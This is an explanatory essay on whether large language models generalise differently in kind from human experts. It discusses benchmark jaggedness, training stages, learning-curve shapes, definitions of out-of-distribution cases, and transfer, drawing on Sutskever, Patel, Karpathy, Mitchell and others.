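# Do large language models generalise differently in kind from human experts?

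## The dispute and the background it needs

Large language models (LLMs) are computer programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on LLMs. These models are trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Over a few years they have gone from writing passable paragraphs to matching specialists on examinations in mathematics, medicine and programming.

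A large language model (LLM) can match a specialist's test score without handling unfamiliar cases as well as the specialist does. An engineer who has designed forty bridges can usually judge a new one, even on ground unlike any she has built on. Performance on cases the learner did not train on is called generalisation. Researchers disagree about whether LLMs generalise as human experts do, only less well, or differ in kind, meaning roughly that more training of the same sort would not close the gap.

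### Expert scores and elementary mistakes

Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's strongest school-age mathematicians. It earned a gold-medal score within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts that result next to one from ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, where the best model was right 50.1% of the time. People were right 90.1% of the time, according to the United Nations University's summary of the report.

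Researchers call such a profile jagged. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed a way to measure it. Take the model's score on a task (x), subtract the human average (μ), and divide by the standard deviation of human scores (σ), which captures how widely people differ:

z = (x − μ) / σ

On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the human average was 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which gives z = 1.99, or about the top 3% of human experts. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% and the same model scored 41%, which gives z = −1.02, or about the bottom 16%. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these z values across tasks. It was 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which had improved much more on the puzzles than on the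 mathematics. Two tasks can only illustrate the method, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge. Because no single person is good at everything either, they compare models with a population, and count a model as jagged only where its strengths and weaknesses differ from the human pattern.

Particular failures can disappear quickly, however. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) reported scores below 1% for the leading models and 100% for people. Six months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Scores also rose on OpenAI's own test of everyday tasks such as shopping and meal planning, from 49.3% for GPT-5.2 to 80% for GPT-6 Astra, released nine months later, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI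 says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*.

Low scores can also reflect how a test was made. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, set out to capture what models could not yet do, so the initial scores of 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8% for o1 are unsurprising. University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* concludes more generally that benchmarks measure task performance, not intelligence. This applies to high scores as much as to low ones. A list of odd failures is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the dispute is about whether those failures have a common cause.

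Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and he called this fundamental. His example was a familiar kind of programming session. The user points out a bug, and the model apologises and introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first. A strong human programmer would probably not keep alternating between the same two bugs.

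The usual reply is that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent sixteen years seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do, and also has whatever evolution built in. A neural network that starts from random numbers has to learn all of that as well as driving. Similarly, a child hears the word "cup" while holding one, whereas a model trained only on text has to work out what cups are from the words that appear around it.

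Test conditions can be unfair as well. In July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled when its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which it said had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. When the harness let the model keep its earlier reasoning and compress its history, the score tripled, and the model finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this explanation, but the size of the change is hard to dismiss.

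The reply still lacks a demonstration, because nobody has given a general learning program the equivalent of a childhood and then taught it to drive in thirty hours. In his essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel considers and rejects several of the objections about unfairness.

### How an LLM learns

An LLM processes text as tokens, which can be words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or other symbols. The model's weights are billions of adjustable numbers that determine what output it produces for a given input. Training is the process of changing these weights, and they contain nearly everything the model has to draw on at the start of a new conversation.

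Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model receives a passage from a very large corpus and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then compares this forecast with the token that actually follows. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token:

loss = −log p(next token | all tokens before it)

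If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.25, the loss is about 1.39; at 0.5, it is about 0.69. An algorithm works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this on more text. The model learns a good deal of grammar and chemistry without being told what either is, because both help to predict text. Sutskever thinks the main strengths of pretraining are the quantity of data and that developers need not think hard about which data to include.

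Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, which people have to choose. Developers pay specialists to write model answers, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. Each skill takes hundreds of these experts or more, according to Patel's essay.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from a grade on its own answer instead of from an example answer. RL works best where a program can check the result, as with a sum or code that must pass tests. In the usual procedure, as Sutskever described it to Patel, the model gets a problem and works through many steps, sometimes thousands, to reach a solution. It learns nothing until it produces that solution, which a grader then scores. Training uses that one score to make every step of the attempt more or less likely in future.

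One common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt the same problem many times and credits each attempt by how far its score is above or below the group's average. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average and the weights get no useful update. RL therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, which is one reason developers buy so many expert demonstrations.

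Developers also choose the tasks used in RL, and they may choose ones that resemble the tests whose scores they will publish. Sutskever believes they do this inadvertently. He thinks this, combined with weak generalisation, could explain why models do so much better on tests than in practical use. He compares the models to a student who has practised for only one kind of contest.

Unlike training, in-context learning leaves a model's weights unchanged and changes only its activations, the intermediate values it computes from a particular text. For example, a user can paste the manual for an unfamiliar programming tool into the prompt (the text that the model receives), and the model can then write working code for that tool.

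| Stage | What the model receives | Do the weights change? | Does the effect outlast the session? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A very large corpus | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | A smaller set of chosen examples | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Grades for its own attempts | Yes | Yes |
| In-context learning | Instructions and examples in the prompt | No | Only if software saves the text and supplies it again |

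The last row is important for comparisons with people because a model in ordinary use does not learn from the work it does. Developers can give it a search tool or a database, or they can retrain it, which may cost millions of dollars, according to Inc. Russia. The same report describes Synapse, a cheaper method from the Georgia Institute of Technology, which uses a second language model to write practice articles and questions about new events and then trains the first model on them. In tests with invented events, Google's Gemma 3 answered 79.07% of questions correctly after training with Synapse, compared with 53.73% with a competing method. Some models became worse at recalling exact figures, such as the wind speed of a fictional hurricane, and for those an ordinary database search still worked better.

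The separation between training and use may not be permanent. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of its own weights with the training tools switched off. Its best edit raised accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session began from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and three smaller versions either made no edit or made edits that broke them. The newspaper found no independent replication.

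### How a person becomes an expert

A radiologist, a doctor who reads medical scans, in a sense begins her training at birth. Long before she hears of a tumour, she has learned to tell objects from their backgrounds, to expect causes to have effects, to talk and to read. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell emphasises the order of this learning. According to Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding*, she says that babies learn concepts before the words for them, while an LLM starts with the words.

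Lectures and textbooks then teach the future radiologist anatomy, physics and the signs of disease, often as an explicit rule with one or two worked examples. A student may do a textbook problem once or twice, whereas a model trained with GRPO makes hundreds to thousands of attempts per task, according to Patel's essay.

Instruction alone does not make an expert, so the trainee also practises with feedback. She reads a scan and writes a report, and a senior colleague corrects it and explains what she missed. Much of what the colleague teaches her is never written down as a rule. Patel made this point to Sutskever about young researchers, who pick up a mentor's way of thinking from conversation and from looking at the mentor's code, without an automatic grader. Learners also supply some feedback themselves. Sutskever gave the example of a teenage driver, who can sense immediately how badly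 the lesson is going.

In the last stage, the radiologist works on real cases, which arrive unsorted, with poor images and incomplete histories. She may learn only weeks later, from a biopsy, whether she was right. She keeps learning as she works, rather than finishing her training and then only applying it, so a scan that surprises her on Monday can change how she reads one on Thursday.

Sutskever doubts that pretraining has a real human counterpart, though he sees some resemblance to both childhood and evolution. He said that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model has and knows far less, but knows it more deeply.

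### Data, reach and representation

People often conflate three questions when they argue about generalisation: how much data a learner needs, how widely it can apply its skill, and what it has represented after learning.

Few people dispute that LLMs need far more data than humans do to learn language. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that babies learn language faster and more efficiently than LLMs, and Patel puts the difference in language data at close to a millionfold. But needing more data does not imply that the resulting skill is narrow. One learner might need a million examples to acquire a skill it can use anywhere, while another might need only three to learn a trick that works only on examples of the same type.

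Reach has to be tested separately, by changing the task after the learning is over. For example, Mitchell and Martha Lewis of the University of Bristol gave people and GPT models letter puzzles such as "If abcd becomes abce, what does ijkl become?" Nearly everyone answers ijkm, and so did the models. Mitchell and Lewis then shuffled the alphabet, for instance by swapping b and u, or replaced the letters with symbols. People still did well, but every GPT model they tested did worse. The models date from early 2024 or before, so the result may not hold for current ones.

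Mitchell reads such failures as a sign that LLMs lack the concepts people use. This claim about representation may be right, but it goes beyond the failures themselves. A model could represent "the next one in the sequence" perfectly well and still lose its place in a strange alphabet. Success is also inconclusive, since two systems can give the same answers by different means. UA.News' *AI and brain mechanisms differ, researchers find* reports an example from vision. A team under Kohitij Kar showed 1,320 images of ten familiar objects to artificial networks and compared the networks with recordings from neurons. The networks predicted the neurons' responses well, but the neurons predicted the networks' internal activity much less well. Comparisons between brains showed no such imbalance. These were vision networks, so for LLMs the finding serves only as a warning against inferring a system's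 mechanism from its score.

### The main positions

- Sutskever suspects that people simply have "better machine learning, period", because they learn mathematics and programming well although evolution had no time to prepare them for either.
- Patel holds that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether", so that larger models of the present type will not become as economical with data as a person is.
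- Mitchell holds that people carry concepts into new situations by analogy and that LLMs do not yet do so reliably.
- Those who see a difference of degree, whose case Patel states in order to answer it, put the human advantage down to evolution, rich sensory experience and a brain with far more connections than any model has weights.
- OpenAI holds, about ARC-AGI-3 at least, that the test settings hid much of what its model could do.

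These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. Someone can accept Patel's view of data and still think that a trained LLM has concepts much like ours. A fundamental gap also doesn't have to be permanent. Sutskever takes human learning as proof that a machine could learn the same way, and he says he has ideas about how to achieve this but declined to discuss them.

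## What would make a difference one of kind

Sutskever calls the gap between models and people fundamental. Those who disagree point to unfair comparisons and missing experience. More examples of failure will not settle the disagreement, because the two sides have not agreed on what "fundamental" means. The claim that LLMs differ in kind from human experts can mean at least four things, and two learners can differ in one of these ways without differing in the others.

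### Four criteria

- The resource criterion: the weaker learner would stay behind however much more data, computing power or size it received, as long as these were of the same sort as before.
- The mechanism criterion: the two learners change by different processes.
- The error criterion: they find different things hard, make different mistakes, and differ in transfer, which is the effect of learning one task on performance in another.
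- The representation criterion: after learning, they have different things stored inside them, such as a general rule in one and a long list of cases in the other.

Suppose two programs each fit a straight line to the same hundred house sales to predict price from floor area. One solves an equation and gets the best line at once. The other starts with a random line and adjusts it thousands of times, each time in the direction that lowers the error. This is gradient descent, which developers also use to train LLMs. The two methods have little in common, but both programs end with the same line, so their predictions for the next house are wrong by the same amount.

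Two children who learn to multiply show the reverse. They have the same sort of brain and both learn by practising, but one memorises products from flash cards and the other learns the column method. Both get full marks up to 12 × 12. The child who learned the column method can also work out 37 × 46. The other child can answer only if that product was on a card, and no set of cards contains every product.

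Errors can differ for more ordinary reasons, such as a gap in experience. A radiologist who trained on adults' scans will misread some children's scans in her first weeks at a children's hospital, but after a year there she would probably stop making most of these mistakes.

| Pair of learners | Would more of the same leave a gap? | Different mechanism? | Different errors and transfer? | Different representations? |
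|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two line-fitting programs | No | Yes | No | No |
| Child with flash cards, child with column method | Yes, on products outside the pile | No | Yes | Yes |
| Radiologist for adults, radiologist for children | No | No | Yes, at first | Partly |

Whether the difference is one of kind can also depend on the task. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) suggested that LLMs may be to animals as aeroplanes are to birds. An aeroplane can cross an ocean faster than any bird, but a bigger engine will not help it land on a twig.

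From here on, "in kind" has the meaning given by the resource criterion, because only that criterion makes a prediction that can be tested by building a larger model and seeing whether the gap closes. The other three criteria count as evidence. Sutskever's remarks to Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* include one difference of degree and one possible difference of kind. He expects RL to benefit from value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well the attempt is going. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows that something went wrong without finishing the game. But Sutskever thinks a model could do the same things without a value function, only more slowly, so this difference is one of degree. He also doubts that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. If he is right, and the gap in generalisation would remain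 at that scale, that gap is one of kind.

### Arguments that move between the criteria

Much of the published case for a difference in kind uses evidence for one criterion to draw a conclusion about another. *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024) asks whether larger models could match people's language abilities, and attributes the differences in task performance to "a different way of 'learning'". It notes that LLMs and people get different types and amounts of evidence about language. That may well be true, but the radiologists also perform differently because they saw different cases, and nobody would say that they learn in different ways.

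*Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) makes a similar argument from "impossible" languages, whose rules no human language could have. It cites experiments in which the human brain distinguished possible languages from impossible ones, and another in which LLMs did not distinguish normal English from English in reverse. It concludes that LLMs and children process language in fundamentally different ways. Bowers, whom it quotes, concludes more narrowly that the languages that are hard for LLMs differ from those that are hard for people because the two have different inductive biases. An inductive bias is a learner's preference for some patterns over others before it sees the data. Two learners can differ in this way just because they start in different states, even if they learn by the same process. And if LLMs can learn languages that people cannot, that is hardly evidence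 that they generalise worse.

Representation is harder to determine. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that LLMs do better than people at subject-verb agreement, as in "the keys to the cabinet are", but are far less capable at real-world inference in ordinary language. As with Mitchell's letter puzzles, neither result shows what the model has stored.

Differences of mechanism are the easiest to list. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave several in a comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. He wrote that brains keep learning as they work, plan with an internal model of the world, and have small cortical circuits that look nothing like the layers of an LLM. He also thinks brains do no true imitative learning, whereas LLM pretraining is almost entirely imitative. Byrnes was arguing against the idea that a brain is in effect an enormous LLM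 with 100 trillion weights, though he concedes that it "hangs together". The post's author agrees that some algorithmic ideas are missing but does not expect them to look very exotic. As the line-fitting programs show, both could be right about the mechanisms without having settled what more scale would do.

*The space of minds* tries to connect mechanism with resources. In it, Karpathy distinguishes the material a system is made of, its learning algorithm, the way it runs, and the "optimization pressure" that shaped it. He thinks the pressure matters most because it "dictates asymptotics", meaning where a learner ends up after unlimited training. An animal that fails at any one important task may die, so evolution favours all-round competence. Models don't face that threat, so their abilities can be more uneven. This is a plausible account of jaggedness, but Karpathy does not measure how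 strong the effect is. Developers can also change the pressure by rewarding a wider range of tasks.

### What a learning curve can show

A learning curve plots a learner's error against the amount of data it has had. Imagine a model and a person who both learn from photographs to tell harmless moles from cancerous ones. Let D be the number of photographs, and suppose that the model's error rate is

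error = D^(−0.3), so that D = error^(−1/0.3)

The model then needs about 2,150 photographs to reach 10% error and about 4.6 million to reach 1%. The numbers are invented, but they follow a power law, as researchers have found pretraining loss does.

Now suppose the person needs a thousandth of the data the model needs at every level of error. She reaches 10% error after about two photographs and 1% after about 4,600. Because the ratio is constant, the two curves are parallel lines on a chart where each step along either axis multiplies by ten, and the model can always match her by studying 1,000 times as many photographs.

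Alternatively, the person's curve could be steeper:

error = D^(−0.6)

She then needs about 46 photographs to reach 10% error and about 2,150 to reach 1%. The model needs the square of her number, which is about 46 times as many photographs as she needs at 10% and about 2,150 times as many at 1%. No fixed multiple of her data is therefore enough for the model to match her at every error rate.

The model's curve could also have a floor:

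error = 0.02 + D^(−0.3)

It now takes about 4,500 photographs to reach 10%, and it never gets to 2%, let alone 1%.

| Target error | Model, D^(−0.3) | Person, 1,000 times less data | Person, D^(−0.6) | Model with a 2% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,150 | 2 | 46 | 4,500 |
| 1% | 4.6 million | 4,600 | 2,150 | Never |
| 0.1% | 10 billion | 10 million | 100,000 | Never |

The error floor is the clearest case of a difference in kind, provided that the person can get below it, but even then it's open to dispute. The photographs may lack information that the person gets elsewhere, for instance from touching the mole, in which case the problem is in the data. Or the model may be too simple. A program that can only draw straight lines will never fit a curve, however many points it gets, but one more adjustable number may be enough to fix that. The resource criterion allows for larger models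 as well as more data, so a floor of that sort would not count as a difference in kind. Floors are also hard to detect in advance. At 2,150 photographs the model with the floor has an error of 12% instead of 10%, and noisy measurements could easily hide the difference.

People are most likely to argue about the steeper curve. The model can still reach any error rate above zero, which suggests a difference of degree. But the amount of data it needs to keep up with the expert grows without limit, and Sutskever told Patel that the data for pretraining is "very clearly finite". Even the constant factor of 1,000 would keep the model from catching up in practice if the world had only 100,000 photographs of moles.

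In the constant-factor case, the model matches the person's error rate once it has seen enough photographs, but it still needs more photographs than the person to get there. Whether people call this a difference of degree or of kind depends partly on what they care about. Someone interested in the finished skill will call it one of degree, while someone interested in the learning may call it one of kind. Patel is concerned with the learning when he writes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that people are on a different scaling curve, and he supports the claim with a calculation that larger models could not make up the difference. But his millionfold gap in language data is a single ratio, and it would take ratios at two or more levels of skill to show whether the human curve is steeper or only shifted.

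The phrase "of the same sort" also needs care. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes Claude, told Patel that early language models generalised poorly because they trained on a narrow range of text. GPT-1 learned from about a billion words, mostly fiction. He said that models began to generalise with GPT-2, which trained on a broad sample of the internet. He expects RL to follow the same path as developers move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. Patel thinks developers are widening the training by adding whatever the models could not do, with little progress in how efficiently the models learn.

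If a difference counts as one of degree whenever new training data removes it, a developer can close every gap by training on the task that revealed it, and the claim of a difference in kind can never be tested. A fairer rule is to count the difference as one of degree only if wider training also improves the model on tasks that the developers left out.

### Which stages to compare

A learning curve also needs a starting point. The person looking at moles has been looking at things since birth, and her eyes and brain are the product of evolution. Whether any of this belongs in her D depends on which parts of a person's history correspond to which parts of a model's training, and pretraining is the hardest part to match.

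The post on the sample efficiency gap compares pretraining to childhood, describing human drivers as "fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run". Karpathy compares it to evolution instead. A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, which it could hardly have learned from scratch, so evolution must have prepared its brain. Developers aren't going to rerun evolution, but they can train models on data from the internet. Karpathy calls this pretraining "our crappy evolution", a practical way to avoid starting from nothing.

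He does not take this to mean that the results are alike. He calls models ghosts because they are trained to imitate human documents, and describes them as "a fundamentally different kind of point in the space of possible intelligences". But in the same essay he says the difference may be only "a matter of initialization", and that developers might bring ghosts closer to animals over time, or the two might drift further apart. His contrast is therefore mainly about mechanism and origins, and he leaves the resource question open.

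In *AGI is still a decade away*, Patel objected that the genome has too little room to store much knowledge, so evolution passes on something closer to a method of learning, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy partly agreed, but said that pretraining both fills the model with facts and builds the internal machinery for solving problems and learning from a prompt. He suspects that the facts hold models back, because models rely on them and do badly on problems the internet doesn't cover. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the machinery, which he calls the "cognitive core".

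Amodei puts pretraining and RL somewhere between evolution and what a person learns on the spot. He told Patel that LLMs start as random weights, whereas a brain starts with its regions already connected to inputs and outputs. He places in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning, and thinks that some human ways of learning have no counterpart in LLMs. He grants that models need far more data than people do and calls this a puzzle, but guesses that it "probably doesn't matter". Sutskever doubts that pretraining has a real human counterpart. Quintin Pope rejects the evolutionary analogy in a separate debate about whether AI abilities will jump suddenly. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he argues that human abilities took off for reasons specific to evolution.

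The choice makes a large difference to the verdict:

| Human counterpart of pretraining | What is left to compare | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood | A person's learning since birth with a model's since random weights | Close to a millionfold in language data |
| Evolution | A person's education with a model's fine-tuning and RL | Smaller, but still large for each new skill |
| Evolution, which also covers fine-tuning and RL | A person's learning on the job with a model's in-context learning | Small, or in the model's favour, when the material fits in the prompt |

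The gap in language data between models and people is largest if pretraining is compared to childhood. If pretraining is compared to evolution instead, its trillions of tokens don't count towards the gap. Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a gap remains even then, because an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language and a pretrained model does. Amodei replies that his company's RL tasks are meant to produce general ability, as broad pretraining did, rather than teach each skill separately. If so, counting all those examples towards one skill overstates how much data that skill needs.

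The comparison most generous to models counts all training as evolution and leaves only what happens in the prompt to compare with what a person learns in a lifetime. Amodei says that models adapt very well within a prompt of a million tokens. Patel asked him why, in that case, companies pay for training tasks that teach a model to use Slack.

Patel also suggested why the two ways of learning might differ so much. He told Karpathy that in one version of Meta's Llama 3, the weights hold about 0.07 bits for each token of pretraining text, while the memory the model uses for a prompt grows by about 320 kilobytes per token, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy likened the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago and the prompt to working memory. On this picture, in-context learning is detailed but temporary, and neither form of learning matches what an expert gains in a year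 at work.

None of these three pairings is clearly right, so a claim that holds under only one of them is weaker than a claim that holds under all three. Sutskever's examples of mathematics and programming are useful because evolution had no time to prepare people for either.

Another approach would be to give a machine something like a childhood and then count only the experience it needs after that. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* suggests that teaching a machine to drive this way would still take some new algorithmic ideas. The paper gives better odds to a machine that gets much more time on the road than a teenager does. It gives a greatly enlarged version of EZ-V2, an existing reinforcement learning program, about a 60% chance of learning to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving, perhaps with a few ordinary additions to its training.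 This version would need more than a thousand times the memory of the computer in a current Tesla.

### The argument in numbered premises

People who see a difference in kind seldom set out their argument in full. In the version below, most of the claims about reach and data come from Sutskever and Patel, and the one about concepts comes from Mitchell. I left out any premise about mechanism because almost everyone accepts that brains and LLMs work differently, and little follows from that alone. Premise 7 is the most important, because without it the other premises describe only a large gap, which further scaling might close.

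1. Human experts can handle cases well outside the range of those they trained on.
2. Training an LLM on a task improves it on similar tasks and does little for it beyond them.
3. LLMs need far more examples than people to reach the same level of skill, even when the comparison gives both sides credit for what they brought to the task.
4. When people and LLMs receive the same lessons, they go on to make different errors on new cases.
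5. People form abstract concepts, meaning representations of a relation or rule that they can apply to new items whatever those items look like. LLMs do not, or do so much less reliably.
6. LLMs cannot make up for these weaknesses by learning an unfamiliar task on the spot, from what is in the prompt.
7. More data, parameters or computing power of the same sort would not remove these weaknesses.
8. Therefore, LLMs generalise differently in kind from human experts.

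## What counts as beyond the training distribution

Premises 1 and 2 both depend on a boundary around what a learner has trained on. Researchers need to know where that boundary lies to test either premise.

A learner's training distribution is the range of examples and tasks, with their frequencies, from which its training data came. It includes examples that are not in the data themselves. A child who has done two hundred sums from a workbook may never have seen 47 + 25, but the workbook could easily have included it, so the sum is inside her training distribution.

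### Absent cases and rare ones

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, strictly define a prompt as out of distribution if the process that produced the pretraining text had zero probability of producing it. They illustrate this with an artificial language in which every sentence is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb. Two rules describe the language: there are as many a's as b's, and no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so no training sentence could begin that way. A model can still obey the first rule by adding two b's.

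Reizinger and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, on this language. It obeyed the first rule on 43.7% of such impossible prompts. To see why training does not fix this number, consider the average loss:

average loss = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

Here p(x) is how often passage x occurs in the training distribution, and q(x) is the probability that the model gives it. A passage that cannot occur has p(x) = 0 and adds nothing to the sum, so training does not constrain how the model would continue it. Reizinger and colleagues also trained two other versions, one with extra data that encouraged the first rule on impossible prompts and one with extra data that discouraged it. All three versions reached the same loss on ordinary sentences but followed the rule at very different rates. The researchers conclude that the 43.7% came from the network's inductive biases.

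Rare passages contribute only slightly to the loss. If a passage makes up a trillionth of the distribution and the model gives it a thousandth of the probability it should, the mistake adds about seven trillionths to the average loss. Reizinger and colleagues prove, for a simplified kind of text, that two models can have almost the same loss even though only one of them learns from examples in the prompt.

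Whether a task is rare or absent in the training data matters for the resource criterion. Ten times as much text from the same source will contain roughly ten times as many examples of a rare task, but still no examples of an absent one. More of the same data may well fix a model's failure at a rare task, so failure at an absent task is better evidence of a difference in kind.

The strict definition works for the strings of a's and b's because the researchers wrote the grammar. No grammar rules out text on the web, where people publish typing errors, invented languages and arithmetic in odd bases, so almost any string has a tiny chance of appearing. For a real LLM, the definition therefore has to specify how a case is described. A case is beyond the training distribution under a given description if the process that produced the training data would practically never produce anything that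 fits that description. The string "48,217 + 35,906" may be absent from a corpus, but it is within the distribution when described as an addition of two five-digit numbers, because such additions are very common.

### New instances, combinations and tasks

A Caesar cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A programmer who has written one with a shift of three and now needs a shift of seven faces a new instance of a known task. If she also knows the programming language Rust but has never written a cipher in it, doing so is a new combination of known skills. If she has only the manual for a language unlike any she has seen, learning to write anything in it is a new task.

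Models can do worse even on new instances of a familiar kind of problem. GSM8k is a set of school mathematics problems that developers have used for years, and GSM1k is a newer set that researchers wrote to match it. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites a study in which some models did up to 8% worse on the newer set. This is probably because the older problems had leaked into the training data.

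Combinations get harder as they gain more levels. Sharma and Chopra also cite a test in which models had to recognise convex functions, whose graphs curve upwards like a bowl, built by nesting simpler functions inside each other. The models' F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, fell from about 1.0 with two levels of nesting to about 0.2 with a hundred. A chain of a hundred steps is unfamiliar even though each step is familiar. Few people would get through a hundred steps without a mistake either, at least without paper.

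There is no sharp line between a new combination of familiar skills and a new task. Someone who learns an unfamiliar board game already knows about dice, turns and pieces, so the game could count as a new combination. But a game in which players change the rules by moving the pieces is harder to describe that way, even if its board and pieces look familiar. Almost every new task becomes a combination of old skills if the skills are described in enough detail.

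### A boundary that outsiders cannot inspect

Leading developers do not publish their training corpora and keep most of their RL tasks private, so outsiders have to estimate what a model has seen. Sharma and Chopra counted public GitHub projects by the programming language their owners had tagged them with. They found 684,596 for Python but only 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare, two languages invented largely for amusement.

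These counts give only a rough idea of exposure, because one project may hold ten lines of code and another ten thousand, and a model can also learn from manuals and forum posts. The abstract of an earlier version of *EsoLang-Bench* gave a 1,000- to 100,000-fold gap in training data, whereas the later GitHub counts give a 340- to 60,000-fold gap. A course assignment at Brown University advises students against using Brainfuck because there seems to be "a fair bit of code" for it. Developers can also generate millions of practice programs, since a computer can run each one and record what it does. Sharma and Chopra think no company would have a commercial reason to do this, which is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can check it.

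A person's training distribution is no easier to inspect. Nobody has a record of every bridge an engineer has seen or heard a colleague mention. When she copes with unfamiliar ground conditions, she may be reasoning from general principles or remembering a similar case she read about twenty years ago.

Even with a complete record of the training data, how much lies outside the training distribution would depend on which tasks are considered. Suppose a model has trained only on addition in base ten. If the tasks are addition in bases 2 to 16, fourteen bases lie outside its training. If the tasks are all those that people do for money, nursing and plumbing lie outside it too. The model could do well at addition across those bases and fail at almost all paid work, so the claim "LLMs fail outside their training distribution" can be true or false depending on which set of tasks the speaker has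 in mind.

### Distance instead of a boundary

Psychologists had the same difficulty with people. Studies disagreed about whether human learning transfers to distant tasks, partly because researchers meant different things by "distant". *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?* (Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci, 2002) proposed describing distance along several dimensions.

Three of these concern what the learner transfers. The skill may be a fixed procedure or a general principle. The improvement may show up as speed, as accuracy or as a better approach. The learner may only have to carry out the skill, or may first have to work out which skill to use. The other six concern how far the context has changed: the field of knowledge, the place, the time since learning, the purpose, the social setting, and the form of the task, such as written or spoken. A student who learns in a physics class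 to vary one thing at a time, and uses the method a year later to find out why her bread does not rise, has dealt with several of these changes at once.

Some of the dimensions mean little for an LLM. Its weights do not fade over a year on a shelf, and it has no classroom to leave. The field, the form of the task, the generality of the skill, and whether the prompt identifies the skill all carry over. They separate three cases that people often put under the same heading:

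| Dimension | Addition in base 9 | Programming in Brainfuck | Proving a new theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field of knowledge | Same | Same | Usually the same |
| Form of the answer | Almost the same | Very different | The same |
| What has to transfer | A procedure with one number changed | General principles of programming | Techniques, and sometimes a new idea |
| Does the task identify the skill? | Yes | Partly | No |

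Barnett and Ceci's list has no weights for combining its dimensions, so it can rank two tasks only if one is further away on some dimension and no nearer on any other. Pyth and Brainfuck come close to such a pair, because both are obscure programming languages but only Pyth derives from Python. In one study, worked examples in the prompt raised models' accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%. Sharma and Chopra found that three worked examples added only 0.8 percentage points on average in five languages that do not resemble Python. The two studies used different models and problems, so the comparison is loose, but it is consistent with examples helping more when the new language is close to a known one.

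### Familiar procedures under changed rules

Base 9 has no digit 9, and each column is worth nine times the one to its right. To add 47 and 25, we start with the right-hand column, where 7 + 5 is twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so we write 3 and carry 1. In the next column, 4 + 2 + 1 is 7, so the answer is 73. In base ten the same digits give 72, so a learner who adds in base ten out of habit will get one digit wrong.

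*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) tested models on eleven tasks with altered rules to separate two explanations of a correct answer. A model that has learned the general procedure for addition should be able to add in any base, whereas one that has mostly absorbed base-ten patterns should do much worse in base 9. The models of the time, including GPT-4, did substantially worse with the altered rules than with the usual ones, but they still got a fair number right, so they were not simply reciting.

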